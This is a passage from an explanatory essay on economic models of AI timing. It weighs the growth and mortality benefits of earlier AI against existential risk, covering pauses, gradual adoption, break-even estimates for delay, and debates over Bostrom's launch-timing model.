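In the first row, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, without limit, so the planner keeps going for decades. In the second row, well-being has a ceiling, and even infinite consumption would make a year of life only one-sixth more valuable than it is today. Immediate, unlimited wealth would therefore justify at most a 14 percent chance of extinction (1 − 6/7 ≈ 0.14). The choice of row largely determines the answer, so an assessor who picks the first row should have evidence for it.

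Additional years of life don't lose value in the same way as additional purchases. Doubling everyone's remaining lifespan, with incomes unchanged, would justify a risk from AI of up to 50 percent in all three rows. Jones likewise finds that the planner tolerates much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. This explains much of the gap between Bostrom's thresholds and the last two rows of the table. Faster growth can justify only a small risk for people who are already fairly well off, much less than a cure for ageing could.

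In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extends Jones's model to include pauses during which safety improves. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the table of best pauses. The code had found the best choice among similar options rather than the best overall, and in the corrected version pausing is best under some assumptions. This mistake is easy to make because a pause of a few months may achieve little even when one of several years is worthwhile. Calculating the result for a wide range of pauses guards against it.

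### Adopting a technology gradually

Society can also introduce a technology one industry at a time and learn about the danger along the way. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) and find that gradual adoption is best. Slower adoption is especially valuable when an industry cannot undo the harm by returning to its old methods.

Suppose AI would earn an industry $10 billion a year but has a 10 percent chance of a hidden flaw. Its use elsewhere would reveal any such flaw within two years. If the industry could switch back cheaply, it should adopt AI at once. If the flaw would cause $300 billion of irreversible damage, the industry should wait, because adopting now would gain $20 billion over the two years but bring an expected loss of $30 billion.

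If AI were three times as productive and the damage also three times as large, the advantage of waiting would grow from $10 billion to $30 billion. Higher productivity is therefore not always a reason to adopt AI sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman find that when the potential damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster improvement calls for slower adoption. Firms left to themselves adopt it too quickly because they do not bear all of the damage it may cause.

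Growiec's *The Economics of p(doom)*, which compares scenarios from extinction to abundance, also favours caution. It finds that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies spending a great deal on safety. In some cases, a typical person would prefer that nobody build AI able to do all economically valuable work.

### A break-even for one year of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76 percent of a world population of 8.2 billion. If AI would prevent all these deaths, delaying it by a year means 62 million more people die. Counting lives alone, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.76 percentage points.

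The table applies this to Gan's common rule with a 12-month cap, to a delay that achieves very little, and to the invented case of three AI companies. It treats every catastrophe as killing everyone.

| Case | Delay | Lives lost to delay | Reduction in risk | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's capped delay | 12 months | 62 million | 28 points | 2.3 billion |
| Delay that achieves little | 12 months | 62 million | 0.1 points | 8 million |
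| Removing the rivalry and its spending | 2 years | 124 million | 3 points | 246 million |
| Removing one of the three companies | 3 months | 16 million | 0.25 points | 21 million |

Gan's delay prevents 37 times as many deaths as it causes. The catastrophe in that model is a loss of human control, which might not kill everyone, but the delay would still be worthwhile if losing control killed 3 percent of people on average. In the second row, delay causes almost eight times as many deaths as it prevents. The two rows differ only in how much a year of delay improves safety. McAleese's guess of one percentage point a year is only slightly above the break-even point.

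If only people now alive count, the expected harm from the added risk in the three-company case is about twice the benefit of arriving two years sooner, so a modest error in either estimate could reverse the answer. When the million-year future counted, the harm was at least 15,000 times the benefit.

The figure of 62 million assumes that AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived. The total would be the same if AI prevented a tenth of deaths in its first year, two-tenths in its second, and so on, because a year's delay would then cause about 6 million additional deaths in each of ten years. The total depends more on the share of deaths that AI eventually prevents. If it prevents half, the additional deaths from a year's delay fall to 31 million and the break-even falls to 0.38 points.

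The break-even is also lower if AI is very dangerous. If launching today has a 75 percent chance of killing everyone, an immediate launch saves the 62 million people only one time in four, and the break-even is 0.19 points. It may also be lower if we count years of life instead of lives, because most people who die in a given year are old. Suppose AI cured diseases without slowing ageing, and each person it saved lived ten more years. Extinction would take about 40 years from the average person, so the break-even would again be 0.19 points.

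Someone who counts lost income as well as deaths needs a larger reduction in extinction risk to justify the same delay. Suppose people have 40 years to live and AI increases the growth of consumption from 2 to 10 percent a year. The income lost through a year's delay is then as bad as roughly one percentage point of extinction risk with the values in the first row of the table on growth, and about 0.3 points with those in the second row.

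Bostrom's timing model attributes many more deaths to a short delay than this calculation does. It turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, more than three times the actual 0.76 percent. Most people alive today are far from old age, so relatively few would die during a wait of a year or two. If the danger starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, using the actual death rate lengthens the best wait from eight months to 11 years. The right answer is probably somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow older. But a recommendation to launch within months may come mainly from the simplified death rate, so an assessor should replace that rate with real mortality figures by age.

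### Consent, fairness and concern for descendants

Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. The commenter who corrected his table objected that, under the simplest model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this horrifying, but the commenter argued that a 97 percent chance of extinction is even worse, because the surviving 3 percent could have descendants.

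Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only when life expectancy rises, not how much risk is acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to judge killing a random group of people differently from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance. The commenter answered that the later models have the same problem at lower risk levels. For example, if a danger of 50 percent falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch under the basic timing model is when the danger is still 32 percent.

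In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. Jan Kulveit made a related point about the comparison with surgery, where the patient's own wishes normally matter. Bostrom replied that one can work out what a choice would mean for different people without settling who should make it.

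The outcome of a race also depends on who decides when to launch. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks than would be best for humanity. Spreading safety techniques may then fail to reduce existential risk, for example if it leads such actors to launch sooner.

Häggström also objects that the analysis leaves out people's concern for future generations. Bostrom does consider concern for living relatives, but he expects its effects roughly to cancel out, because grandparents may want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren and young people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents. This doesn't cover people who care about children not yet born or about humanity's survival. Bostrom answered that he doesn't regard the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics, but that it may be part of a more plausible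 view.

Participants in the same discussion disagreed about how strong this concern is. One participant pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the simplest way did not consider extinction uniquely bad. Another replied that governments plan many decades ahead for nuclear waste and climate change, and that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive stayed happy. Bostrom thinks governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

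Even a fairly weak concern for descendants can greatly change the timing. The commenter who had corrected the table calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for future generations. If the danger starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, they maximize their own life expectancy, at 1,120 years, by waiting eight months. If they waited 11 years instead, they could still expect 1,008 years, and the danger at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19.
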